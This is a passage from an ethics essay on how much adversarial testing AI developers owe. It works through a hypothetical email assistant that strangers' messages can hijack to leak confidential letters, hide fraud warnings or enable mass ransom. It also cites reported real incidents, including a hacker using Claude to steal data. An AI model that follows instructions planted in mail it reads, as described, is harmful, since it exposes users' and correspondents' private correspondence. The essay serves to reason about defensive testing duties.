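A developer that skipped its tests might say it didn't know about the weakness. The mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford examined a similar excuse in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He has heard that it may not be seaworthy, and he considers an expensive overhaul. But he convinces himself that the ship is safe because it has survived many voyages and Providence will protect the families on board. He watches it leave without worry, and when it sinks he collects the insurance money.

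Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths because the owner, though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford added that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. On this view, the two firms that cancelled the same week of hijacking tests are equally guilty, even though thieves attacked only one of them.

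The email firm most closely resembles the shipowner in the ordinary hijack. In CAISI's competition, at least one attack succeeded against every model tested, so any developer of such an assistant has good reason to doubt its own product's security. The comparison is weaker for the slow campaign of harmless messages, because the firm has only one engineer's speculation as evidence.

Someone can also be at fault without having had any doubts. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know about the danger, but only because he hasn't read the medical journal that reported it. Smith called such an earlier failure a "benighting act", meaning one that leaves a person unaware of the danger when they later do harm.

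In *Ignorancia culpable*, a paper on engineers' responsibility for what they don't know, González-Martín (2022) takes from Smith three ways people become culpably ignorant. They may investigate too little, as a firm does when it cancels its tests. They may make the truth harder to discover later, as a firm would if it kept no record of what its assistant sent. Or they may draw a poor conclusion from the evidence they have, as a firm would if it saw a hijack succeed in a test account and assumed that real mailboxes were safe.

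Defenders of the full duty can argue from these cases that ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. On this view, a developer that overlooks a foreseeable attack is to blame for its ignorance, because it could have found the attack and should have looked for it.

Limiting the duty to foreseeable attacks protects developers from blame for what nobody could have expected. González-Martín describes a driver who keeps to the speed limit and hits an Iberian lynx that suddenly crosses the road. Neither road signs nor his navigation system had warned him that lynxes lived nearby. He did nothing wrong by not checking for them.

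The argument has a gap, because people are not to blame for everything they could have found out. Far more information is available than anyone could absorb, and much of it bears in some way on harm to others. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested that the effort people owe should be proportional to the harm their ignorance might cause. By that standard, a company usually owes more than an individual, since its decisions affect many more people and it can divide the work among its staff and hire specialists. But the standard also means that a developer can leave some minor attacks unexplored without being to blame.

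The claim that a developer "should have known" also presupposes a duty to find out, so it can't establish that duty. The duty must have another source, most plausibly the risk that the release imposes on others. The cases of the shipowner and the doctor show that a developer can't escape the duty by managing not to think about it.

*Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), a post by the consultant Alexandra Frye on the American Philosophical Association's blog, applies this idea to companies that use AI. Frye borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which covers what people know they don't know, and opaque ignorance, which covers what they can't yet imagine. People can reduce conscious ignorance by designing tests for it. Frye argues that companies have plenty of conscious ignorance about AI, since they already know that models fabricate answers and perform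 badly in situations unlike their training data. She concludes that companies have a duty to anticipate and monitor these failures.

Agent hijacking is an example of conscious ignorance. The email firm knows that a stranger's message can hijack its model, but it doesn't know which wording will work. The slow campaign was a case of opaque ignorance until the engineer mentioned it in a meeting and made the firm aware of a gap in its knowledge. That awareness seems enough to require the firm to give the idea some thought, though not necessarily to run a full test.

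### Blame for not knowing

Gideon Rosen, in papers published in 2003 and 2004, raised a deeper objection to blaming people for acting in ignorance. Applied to the email firm, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. The firm releases an assistant without knowing that strangers can hijack it. It is to blame for the release only if it is to blame for not knowing.
2. It is to blame for not knowing only if its ignorance came from some earlier blameworthy act or omission, such as cancelling the tests.
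3. It is to blame for cancelling the tests only if it knew that this was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing that too.
4. If it did not know, the same question arises about some still earlier decision, and so on until someone did what they knew to be wrong.

On this view, if nobody at the firm ever knowingly did wrong, nobody is to blame. Rosen thought that outsiders can rarely be confident that anyone did. Michael Zimmerman, who had reached a similar conclusion in 1997, gave an example of knowingly doing wrong. Perry signs up for first-aid training but deliberately skips the session on accident victims, even though he believes he shouldn't because he won't know how to treat them. A manager who cancelled the hijacking tests while thinking the firm ought to run them would also be knowingly doing wrong, but a manager who sincerely believed that finding weaknesses was the customers' job would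 not.

William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that ignorance can be culpable even when it doesn't result from knowing wrongdoing. He thought people were culpable if they could reasonably have been expected to correct their ignorance, given their abilities and opportunities, but failed to because of a vice such as overconfidence or dogmatism. Neil Levy objected that it isn't reasonable to expect people to correct a mistake when nothing in their own outlook gives them a reason to. The dispute matters for developers because an overconfident founder may see no reason to doubt the product.

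González-Martín prefers a reply from Rik Peels, who argued that people can be to blame because of beliefs they hold but are not thinking about at the time. Peels imagined a babysitter who learns that a four-year-old is severely allergic to milk, forgets about it, and gives her a glass of milk an hour later. The babysitter is clearly to blame, although he doesn't realise he is doing anything wrong. Most engineers who build language-model products know that outsiders can manipulate these products, so they are to blame if they fail to think about it. This reply applies better to trained engineers than to a hobbyist who has never heard of agent hijacking.

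A company can also fail to know something that its employees could work out together. In another of González-Martín's examples, two engineers work on drones that learn from the behaviour of police officers. One studies how the drones learn from people, and the other studies police misconduct. Together they have enough evidence to predict that the drones may learn to do serious harm, but they never compare their results, and some of the drones later kill people. He argues that the two are jointly to blame. At the email firm, a security engineer might know how to hijack the model, while a product manager knows that most users let it send messages without asking. If the two drew up a threat model together, they would see the danger.

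The most direct reply to Rosen is that his argument concerns blame, and people can break a duty without deserving blame for it. One of Rosen's examples was an American father in 1952 who treated his daughters less fairly than his sons because nearly everyone around him thought that was natural. Rosen thought the father might be blameless but accepted that the unequal treatment was wrong. Similarly, a developer who has spent a whole career among people who never test their products may deserve some sympathy, but may still have had a duty to test.

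### Access, skill and profit

The developer is often the only party with full access to a system before release. It can remove the safeguards, inspect the training data and run thousands of attacks in private. It also employs people who understand the model, and it will profit if the product succeeds. Users and the people they correspond with have none of these advantages. If somebody ought to test the system before it can harm anyone, the developer seems the obvious choice.

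According to ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, software engineers' roles give them significant opportunities to do good or cause harm. González-Martín argues that engineers have a stronger duty than users to know a technology's implications, because only they have the specialist knowledge needed to design it safely.

However, being able to do something does not by itself create a duty to do it. An independent security researcher may be better at hijacking language models than anyone at the email firm, but she has no obligation to test the firm's product. Earning a profit doesn't create the duty either. A pension fund that owns shares in the firm also profits from the assistant, and nobody expects its trustees to test it.

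The argument works better as a way of deciding who should carry out a duty that already exists. The firm differs from the researcher because it is about to release the assistant. Its access and skill then explain why it, rather than its users, should examine the danger, and its profits are a reason for it to pay for the work. Talbot Page made a similar point in 1986, writing that a firm that produces a risky chemical gambles with the health of its workers, customers and the public. He thought the firm should pay for any resulting damage, even if it had done nothing blameworthy, partly because this was fair and partly because it would encourage the firm to do better research.

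The claim that only the developer can test also needs qualifying. Frye points out that the business deploying an AI system typically controls its goals, monitoring and restrictions, so some weaknesses will appear only in the deployer's product. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, outsiders can test it as thoroughly as the developer can. But they can do so only after publication, when the developer can't recall the copies, which makes testing before release more important.

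Developers can also use their expertise as an excuse to keep others from testing their systems. Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020), in *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, a talk for computing professionals, listed "We know the system, so we are best equipped to test it" among the claims that people should distrust, alongside the refusal to show anyone the tests because the system is proprietary. One of their examples was voting machines in South Carolina that recorded more votes than there were voters. A developer's special access therefore gives it a duty to make sure somebody tests the system competently. If its own staff are too close to the product to test it well, it should let outsiders do so.

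### Professional and international standards

Some organisations have already written down duties of this kind. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, adopted its current code of ethics in June 2018. Principle 2.5 calls for comprehensive and thorough evaluations of computer systems, including their possible risks, and for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing risks in machine-learning systems (ACM, 2018). Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals must reassess them frequently while the system is in use, or else not deploy it.

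Principle 2.9 of the code also requires professionals to exercise due diligence in making systems secure and to protect them against both accidental and intentional misuse. Under the same principle, the best option may be not to build a system if misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable. Under Principle 1.2, professionals must report signs of danger and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The engineer who raised the slow campaign in a meeting had therefore done part of what the code requires.

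The ACM code comes close to the full duty, but it doesn't require professionals to test for every foreseeable attack. They should "strive" to be thorough, and Principle 3.5 warns that they are unlikely to anticipate every condition in which a system might operate. The code also addresses individuals more than companies. If a firm's managers cancelled the tests, its engineers could comply by objecting, while the firm would have made no commitment to ACM.

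Under Principle 11 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), every business has a responsibility to avoid infringing human rights, "over and above compliance with national laws". The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework adds that companies should follow the higher standard where national law falls short. Under Principle 17, businesses should carry out due diligence, a continuing process in which they look for possible harm, act on what they find, check whether the response works and tell others what they have done. They should assess their effects on human rights before major decisions such as a product launch.

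The email firm has this responsibility because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, one of the documents the principles rely on, protects the privacy of correspondence. The principles do not mention adversarial testing, but the firm could hardly assess the danger to its users' email without attempting some attacks. The principles don't fit the case perfectly, because much of their text about harm by others concerns business partners, and a thief who emails a user is neither a supplier nor a client. The stronger argument is that the firm would contribute to the harm through its own conduct, which the principles define to include omissions.

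Principle 17 also allows businesses to set priorities. If a company has so many suppliers and clients that checking them all would be unreasonably difficult, it should concentrate on the areas where the risk to human rights is greatest. Similarly, the 2018 due diligence guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, lets companies that cannot address every harm at once begin with the most severe and likely ones. The OECD published due diligence guidance specific to AI in February 2026. If developers treat attacks in the same way, these standards support a duty to investigate the serious ones first, and perhaps allow developers to leave some of the others uninvestigated.

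### Whether a code can create a duty

A published standard might create a duty or record one that people already had, and ACM's code has elements of both. Its foreword calls it "a contract among ourselves as professionals", which suggests that members take on new obligations by joining, as people do by making a promise. Companies' public promises about testing might bind them in the same way. But the preamble says that the code expresses the conscience of the profession, which suggests that it records what computing professionals already believed.

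If ACM's code were only a contract, it would bind few developers. ACM can discipline only its own members, with penalties ranging from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. Engineers who never joined have not promised to follow the code. The UN principles expressly create no new obligations in international law, and the OECD's guidance consists of recommendations.

These texts more plausibly report duties than create them. If ACM deleted Principle 2.5 tomorrow, few people would conclude that engineers could release machine-learning systems without examining the risks, because the danger to users would be the same. On this interpretation, the code is evidence of what developers owe. It carries some weight because experienced practitioners wrote it and consulted their profession, but they could have asked for too much or too little.

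They may also have been describing an ideal, and falling short of an ideal isn't always wrong, as the discussion of supererogation showed. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, says an earlier code presented its principles as goals and ideals to which a responsible professional should aspire. The 2018 code is firmer in places, since it refers to obligations and treats violations as inconsistent with membership, but its foreword still describes it as a guide to professionals' aspirations.

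A text that only reports a duty can still change what people owe one another. ACM describes its code as a public statement of the profession's responsibilities, and a customer who reads it may reasonably expect engineers to have evaluated the product. Under Principle 3.7 of the code, if a system becomes part of society's infrastructure and no appropriate standard of care exists, professionals must make sure that someone develops one. This duty is useful where nobody agrees on how much testing is enough.

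### From serious attacks to all foreseeable ones

The argument from risk clearly supports testing against the ordinary hijack, which is likely, and the ransom attack, which would be ruinous. It gives less support to testing against attacks that are both rare and trivial, because leaving them out would hardly change the estimate of total risk. The argument from ignorance seems to support testing against every foreseeable attack, but Rescher's standard limits how much effort a developer owes. The developer's access and skill help to show who should test but do little to show how much testing is owed. The UN and OECD standards allow companies to set priorities.

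Defenders of the full duty still have at least one good reason to look beyond the obviously serious attacks, which is that attackers choose their methods. A machine part that fails at random once in a million uses will keep failing at about that rate even if nobody inspects it. But a weakness in an email assistant may cause no trouble for a year and then affect thousands of users within days, because a thief has discovered it and told others. A developer that tests only for today's common attacks may push criminals towards the ones it ignored.

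The other reason for thorough testing is that a developer often can't tell how serious an attack is until someone tries it. Suppose a developer doesn't test a certain kind of message because it believes the 
message can only make its assistant file emails in the wrong folder. A test might have shown that the same kind of message can hide a bank's fraud warnings from the user.

These reasons support broad testing more than deep testing. They suggest that a developer should consider every foreseeable kind of attack and try at least a few examples of each, unless the system's design already makes that kind impossible. They don't show that a developer must test every variation, or study a minor attack as closely as a ruinous one. This duty is weaker than a literal duty to test against all foreseeable attacks, but it requires more than testing only the attacks that look serious in advance.

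To test the slow campaign of harmless messages, the firm's engineers could start by writing a few dozen messages, giving them dates spread over several months, and loading them all into a test mailbox at once. If the assistant then passed a confidential letter to the wrong person, the firm would have found a serious weakness within a few days. If it didn't, a longer or subtler version of the attack might still succeed, but none of the four arguments shows that the firm must spend months simulating correspondence to find out.

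## The view that developers owe reasonable care and no more

Defenders of the reasonable-care duty agree that the email firm must test its assistant, whatever the law says, but they disagree with defenders of the full duty about when the firm may stop. They think a developer has a duty to run a test only if the harm it can expect to prevent outweighs the cost of the test.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that under American law a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it. In one of their examples, a company releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think a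 court could plausibly hold the company liable. On the reasonable-care view, the company needed to look seriously for attacks that could do damage on that scale, but it could have avoided blame without trying every attack.

### Due care in business ethics

Business ethicists have a similar view of manufacturers. In his textbook *Business Ethics* (1982), the philosopher Manuel Velasquez compared three accounts of what a manufacturer owes its customers. On the contract view, it owes them what it promised and an honest description of the product. On the social costs view, it must pay for every injury the product causes, even one that nobody could have prevented. The due care theory falls between these two. It holds that manufacturers must take care that their products don't hurt people, because buyers know far less about how a product works and what could go wrong with it, and so have to rely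 on the manufacturer.

Reasonable care requires a manufacturer to research a design's hazards before selling the product, keep faulty items from leaving the factory, and warn people about dangers it can't remove. If it has taken all reasonable steps and someone still gets hurt, it has done nothing wrong. The email firm would have to test the assistant against likely attacks, check that updates don't undo earlier fixes, and tell users which weaknesses remain.

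The argument from reliance applies even more strongly to people who write to the firm's users, since they can't protect themselves by reading reviews or choosing a rival's product. But Velasquez recognised that the theory lacks a clear method for deciding when a manufacturer has taken enough care, although a judge had proposed one 35 years earlier.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank. The bargee, the employee in charge of the barge, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have reported the leak in time for nearby tugs to pump out the water.

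In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Learned Hand, the judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, had to decide whether the owner of a barge that had broken away shared the blame. He said the owner was careless if the burden of adequate precautions (*B*) was less than the probability that the barge would break away (*P*) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (*L*). The harbour was crowded and crews were working in a hurry during the war, so an accident was fairly likely. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

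Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare the cost of a precaution with the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. A test reduces the loss only if it finds a flaw and the developer then repairs it. If *d* is the chance that the test finds the flaw and *f* is the chance that the repair works, then:

expected saving = *P* × *L* × *d* × *f*

The developer owes the test if it costs less than this.

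Hand wrote the formula for a court, but it also works as a moral test because it gives other people's losses the same weight as the firm's own. If a firm would spend $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000 to itself, but not to spare a stranger the same loss, it is treating the stranger as less important. The formula also depends on what the firm could have known when it decided, not on whether an attacker later turned up, so the result is the same for both firms that cancelled the same week of hijacking tests.

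Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, compares reasonable care with two other legal standards. Under customary care, which courts apply to doctors, professionals need only follow an established practice in their field, even a minority one. Utmost care, which has applied to innkeepers and to carriers such as railways, means the best care possible. Choi thinks customary care is arguably a better fit for AI developers, because their methods are changing quickly and experts disagree about them. He doubts that anyone can say what utmost care would add in practice and warns that it could turn into liability without fault.

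Customary care is hard to defend as a moral standard, because it would require no testing in a field where nobody tests. Reasonable care avoids this problem. In law, it holds unpaid hobbyists and paid experts alike to what a reasonably prudent developer would know, but it doesn't require them to use cutting-edge research that few others have adopted. The Hand formula can be more demanding. Under it, a firm should test its system against a newly published attack that could ruin thousands of people if the test would take only an afternoon, even if few of its competitors have heard of the attack.

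### The email assistant in figures

All the figures in this example are invented. Repairs are assumed to work 80% of the time and cost nothing extra, and the chance of each attack is the chance that it happens before the firm's next major release.

| Test | Chance of a damaging attack | Loss | Chance the test finds the flaw | Cost of the test | Expected saving | Does the firm owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
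| Ordinary hijack, first round | 20% | $10 million | 60% | $200,000 | $960,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary hijack, second round | 10.4% | $10 million | 20% | $200,000 | $166,400 | No |
| Mass ransom attack | 0.1% | $1 billion | 50% | $500,000 | $400,000 | No |
| Mass ransom attack, if twice as likely | 0.2% | $1 billion | 50% | $500,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| Slow campaign of harmless messages | 0.01% | $10 million | 50% | $50,000 | $400 | No |

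Before any testing, the ordinary hijack has a 20% chance of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $2 million. The first round of tests has a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and the repair has an 80% chance of working, so the round reduces the expected loss by 48%, or $960,000. The round costs $200,000, so the firm would be wrong to skip it.

The first round leaves an expected loss of $1.04 million. A second round would cost the same as the first, but its chance of finding the flaw has fallen to 20% because the easy discoveries have already been made. It would reduce the expected loss by $166,400, which is less than it costs, so the firm may stop. Comparing the two amounts gives developers a rule for when to stop testing, which the full duty lacks. Stopping doesn't mean that the assistant is safe, since more than half of the original expected loss remains.

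Reasonable care also doesn't require testing against every foreseeable attack. The slow campaign is foreseeable, because one of the firm's engineers thought of it, but a $50,000 test would save only $400. Even loading a few dozen messages into a test mailbox would probably cost more than that. Reasonable care would require the firm to spend about $400, perhaps by paying an engineer to think about the idea for a few hours and write down what would make it more worrying.

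Defenders of the full duty can reply that the 0.01% chance is too low if thieves switch methods once the firm has blocked the ordinary hijack, and that the loss may be larger than the firm expected. The formula can account for both points. The firm should revise its estimates after each repair, and a quick look at many kinds of attack is itself a precaution that may be worth its cost. The reasonable-care duty then requires nearly as broad a search as the more moderate version of the full duty, though the two still differ over an attack that looks minor after the quick look.

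The mass ransom attack, on about 100,000 mailboxes at once, is the hardest case. The firm owes the test if the chance of the attack is 0.2% but not if it is 0.1%, because the threshold is 0.125%, or one in 800. Nobody at the firm could tell from experience whether the true chance is above or below that threshold.

### The case against a stricter standard

Ramakrishnan, who also co-wrote the 2024 essay on tort law, defends reasonable care at much greater length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues mainly against strict liability, which would make even a careful developer pay damages. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. He also imagines one that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can reach many more computers with malicious software. He finds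 it implausible that the developers should have to pay just because their products helped.

His main reason is that developers receive only part of the value they create. A general-purpose model benefits its users, their employers and people who never pay for it. If a developer had to pay for all the harm but collected only some of the benefit, it would have a reason to withhold functions that do more good than harm. For example, suppose people ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer were liable whenever someone used an answer to hurt themselves, it might make the model refuse far too often. Making it liable only when giving the answer was unjustified would bring its interest closer to the public's.

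Some supporters of strict liability, including the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, propose government subsidies to make up for the lost benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't give a developer any more reason to answer a particular question. The government would have to subsidise particular functions in particular circumstances, which he thinks would take a lot of expertise and is unlikely to happen soon.

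The argument about benefits carries over only in part, because strict liability determines who pays after an accident, while the full duty determines what a developer must do before one. The argument does show that the burden of a test includes more than what the firm spends. If six more months of testing would keep a useful assistant from the people who need it, their loss also belongs in *B*.

Reasonable care can also require a developer not to release a product. Weil objects that negligence law covers only failures to take extra precautions, so a defendant who carries out a dangerous activity as carefully as possible can't be held liable under it. Ramakrishnan answers that the decision to release can itself be careless. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a ball from a cricket ground, in which Lord Reid said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground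 at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk.

If the chance of the mass ransom attack is 0.1%, the firm doesn't owe the $500,000 test, but the assistant still carries an expected loss of $1 million from that attack alone. Even when no further test is worth buying, the firm must separately decide whether the assistant does enough good to justify the risk of releasing it.

Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence focuses attention on the right question about testing. Under California's standard jury instruction on defective designs, jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was and what a safer design would have cost, which are close to Hand's three quantities. But developers train a model through an automated search, and nobody designs most of its behaviour. When a hidden flaw hurts someone, the complaint is often that the developer tested too little or ran the wrong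 tests. Ramakrishnan argues that jurors can see this more easily if they are simply asked what a reasonably careful person would have done.

Ramakrishnan admits that the threat of lawsuits can discourage testing. A company that investigates its product can point to its diligence, but its records may also help a victim prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. A selfish firm would count the added liability as a cost of testing. The moral version of the formula should leave it out, because the firm would owe that compensation to someone it had wronged, and avoiding such a debt can't justify staying ignorant. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone isn't enough. He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks before harm occurs, with independent parties checking their work.

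### A loss larger than the company

A firm that considers only its own money will also test too little when the possible harm exceeds everything it owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the threat of damages can't give a company enough financial reason to prevent such harms, because it can't pay more than it has.

Ramakrishnan gives figures for calculating the difference. A developer with assets of $5 billion might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An advanced programme costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

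Under the Hand formula, the developer has a duty to run the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced programme but reduces the expected loss by a further $800 million (0.4% of $200 billion). A purely selfish developer that had to pay for any catastrophe, whether or not it had been careful, would stop at the basic programme. It can lose at most $5 billion, so moving from the basic to the advanced programme would cost it an extra $40 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion).

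Ramakrishnan uses the example to show an advantage of negligence over strict liability. A developer that can escape liability by proving it took reasonable care has a reason to buy the better programmes. For the ethical question, the example shows how far the duty of reasonable care can differ from ordinary business prudence, although both involve comparing costs with benefits.

### Guesses about rare disasters

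In *Moisan v. Loftus*, which he decided two years after *Carroll Towing*, Hand said that the quantities in his formula can seldom be estimated even approximately. The historical record is little help in estimating them for attacks on AI systems.

For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (2024), Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023 for incidents in which attackers had exploited weaknesses in AI systems and done real harm. They found only six that fully met their criteria. In one, strangers used text instructions to hijack an automated Twitter account that ran on a language model. In another, criminals deceived the facial recognition in a Chinese local government's tax system and obtained $77 million through fake invoices. Tuovinen and Halunen took the small number as a sign that the problem was small at the time, but thought their search had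 probably missed some cases. Ramakrishnan cites a more recent report, from February 2026, of a hacker who used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. But a handful of varied cases is too little evidence to determine whether the email firm's chance of a mass ransom attack is 0.1% or 0.2%.

Engineers in other industries have long used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chances of disasters that have rarely or never happened. The method gained prominence during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power. Analysts work out which sequences of events could lead to a disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and estimate the chance of each step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI systems. Assessors look for hazards systematically, starting from the system's capabilities,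 its knowledge and what it can access. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

For the email firm, a mass ransom attack might require three steps. Criminals must decide to attempt it, find a message that hijacks the assistant, and get through thousands of mailboxes before anyone stops them. If each step has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the attack has a 0.1% chance. The firm can investigate these steps more easily than the whole attack. It could ask fraud investigators about the criminals' interest and run a drill to see how quickly its staff would notice the thefts. A small trial of hijacking messages would help it estimate the chance of the second step, so the firm may need to do some testing before it can decide how much it owes.

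Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because nobody can justify a precise figure for an event without precedent. Broad bands are often enough to decide whether a firm owes a test. If the firm estimated the likelihood of the ransom attack at between 0.01% and 0.1%, the test would save between $40,000 and $400,000, and the firm wouldn't owe it anywhere in that band. If the estimate were between 0.1% and 1%, the test would save between $400,000 and $4 million, and the firm would owe it almost everywhere in the band.

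An attack near the boundary needs more thought, and uncertainty about how likely it is can be a reason to test. Suppose the firm thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.5%. The average is 0.255%, which gives an expected saving of just over $1 million, so the firm should run the test even though the true chance may well be 0.01%.

Probabilistic risk assessment works less well for AI than for power stations. An engineer can divide an electricity network into generators, lines and breakers, and combine their known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts in this way, and that its behaviour may change with new training or a new setting. Assessors may also miss a hazard altogether. The method can make estimates of AI risk more disciplined and easier to criticise, but they are still largely guesses.

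The guess also comes from the firm, which saves money if the number is low. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer. A manager at the email firm who wanted to keep the launch date could cancel the ransom test by writing 0.1% instead of 0.2%.

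Defenders of reasonable care can reply that the duty depends on the estimate a competent and honest developer would make, not on the firm's preferred number. Publishing the assumptions behind the estimate would let outsiders challenge them, or an independent assessor could make the estimate. These are good replies, but they add to what the firm must do. A developer can't credibly claim to have met a duty that depends on its estimates if it keeps them private and has nobody check them.

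### Who gains and who loses

The Hand formula treats a dollar saved by the firm as equal to a dollar lost by a stranger. Critics call this unfair because the firm chose to create the risk and keeps the profits, while the stranger never agreed to the risk. The barge owner in *Carroll Towing*, who left his barge unattended, was at least risking his own property as well as other people's.

Defenders can answer that the public also gains from a useful product, as Ramakrishnan argues, and that the firm can compensate the people it hurts. But the public benefit doesn't help a correspondent who gains nothing from the assistant. Compensation helps her only if she finds out what happened, and money may not make up for the exposure of a private letter.

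A better response is to give strangers' losses extra weight. British safety law does something similar. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If the email firm counted other people's losses double, the second round of hijacking tests would be worth $332,800 and the ransom test $800,000, so it would have a duty to run both. The slow campaign test would be worth only $800, far below its cost. The extra weight therefore adds duties in close cases without requiring developers to test for everything. No formula can determine the right weight, so people who accept the reasonable-care duty can still disagree about how much testing it requires.

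### Putting a price on a life

The formula works only if the firm can put a dollar value on every harm included in *L*, and some of those harms are deaths. For example, a violent man might hijack the assistant to find out where his former partner now lives, and then kill her.

Many people find it repugnant to weigh the cost of safety against lives, and the Ford Pinto is the usual example. In the 1970s, Ford prepared an analysis for the federal safety regulator. It covered changes that would reduce fires from leaking fuel in cars and light trucks nationwide. Using the regulator's figure of $200,000 per death, Ford estimated that the changes would prevent about $50 million of harm at a cost of $137 million. The public came to believe that Ford had used this analysis to decide not to fix the Pinto, but the legal scholar Gary Schwartz later showed that the story was largely a myth.

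The objection still stands after the history is corrected, but it is hard for any firm to avoid. A firm that stops testing has accepted a small chance that someone will die and has implicitly decided that more testing wasn't worth the money. Writing down the price it puts on a life at least lets other people say that the price is too low. Ford's $200,000 would be far too low today, since the US Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million when it evaluates safety measures.

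Money can also be a poor measure of harm when nobody dies. A theft of $5,000 that would only annoy a wealthy investor could be a disaster for a pensioner with no other savings. A firm that measures *L* only in money will do too little to protect poorer users, so the moral version of the formula should measure how much worse people's lives would be.

### Small savings and grave harms

Contractualists have a deeper objection. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject, and that any objection to a principle must be made on behalf of a single individual. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that a vast number of people are watching. Scanlon thought the station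 must rescue Jones at once, however many viewers there are, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

The Hand formula allows the kind of addition that Scanlon rejected. Suppose the email firm passes the $500,000 cost of the ransom test on to its 100,000 users, at $5 each. If the attack happens, victims lose $10,000 on average, and some lose much more. A contractualist may say that nobody could reasonably complain about paying $5 to spare someone else such a loss, so the firm should run the test.

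Other contractualists, including Johann Frick in a 2015 paper on social risk, compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. In the example, each user has a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000, an expected loss of $10. The test removes 40% of that loss, so it is worth $4 to each user but costs each of them $5. If they cared only about expected monetary loss, they would all have reason to prefer going without the test. This approach gives the same answer as the Hand formula because the people who save the money also run the risk.

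The reply works only for the users. Someone who writes to a user shares the risk but doesn't save the $5, so the firm can't tell her that skipping the test improves her prospects. Contractualism therefore supports giving extra weight to the losses of people who aren't users.

The older contractualist approach compares the victim's actual loss with what each other person would have had to give up to prevent it, which leads back to the problem of paralysis. Almost every useful activity eventually kills somebody, and the victim's complaint would always outweigh the small sacrifice needed from anyone else.

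Refusing ever to add up different people's losses would also weaken the case for preventing catastrophes. A disaster that ruins 100,000 people seems far worse than one that ruins a single person, and the simplest explanation is that their losses add up. Ramakrishnan thinks that for gigantic risks, such as biological catastrophe, reducing total harm may matter much more than justice between the developer and a particular victim. He doesn't claim the same for smaller harms, and most attacks on an email assistant would cause much smaller ones.

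## The view that nothing is owed beyond the law, or that others owe it

Defenders of the full duty and defenders of reasonable care agree that the email firm must test its assistant against the ordinary hijack, even if no law requires it to. Some people reject this because they think a company that obeys the law and makes money for its owners has done all it should. Others agree that somebody ought to run the tests but think it should be the companies that deploy the models, or the state.

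### Friedman on profit and its limits

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money. Shareholders lose it if profits fall, customers if prices rise, and employees if wages fall. Any of them could have given the money to the same cause themselves.

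Friedman did not object to good works that pay for themselves. If a week of hijacking tests would cost the email firm less than the lost customers and lawsuits it would prevent, the executive should approve it on ordinary business grounds. The dispute is over tests that protect strangers at the owners' expense.

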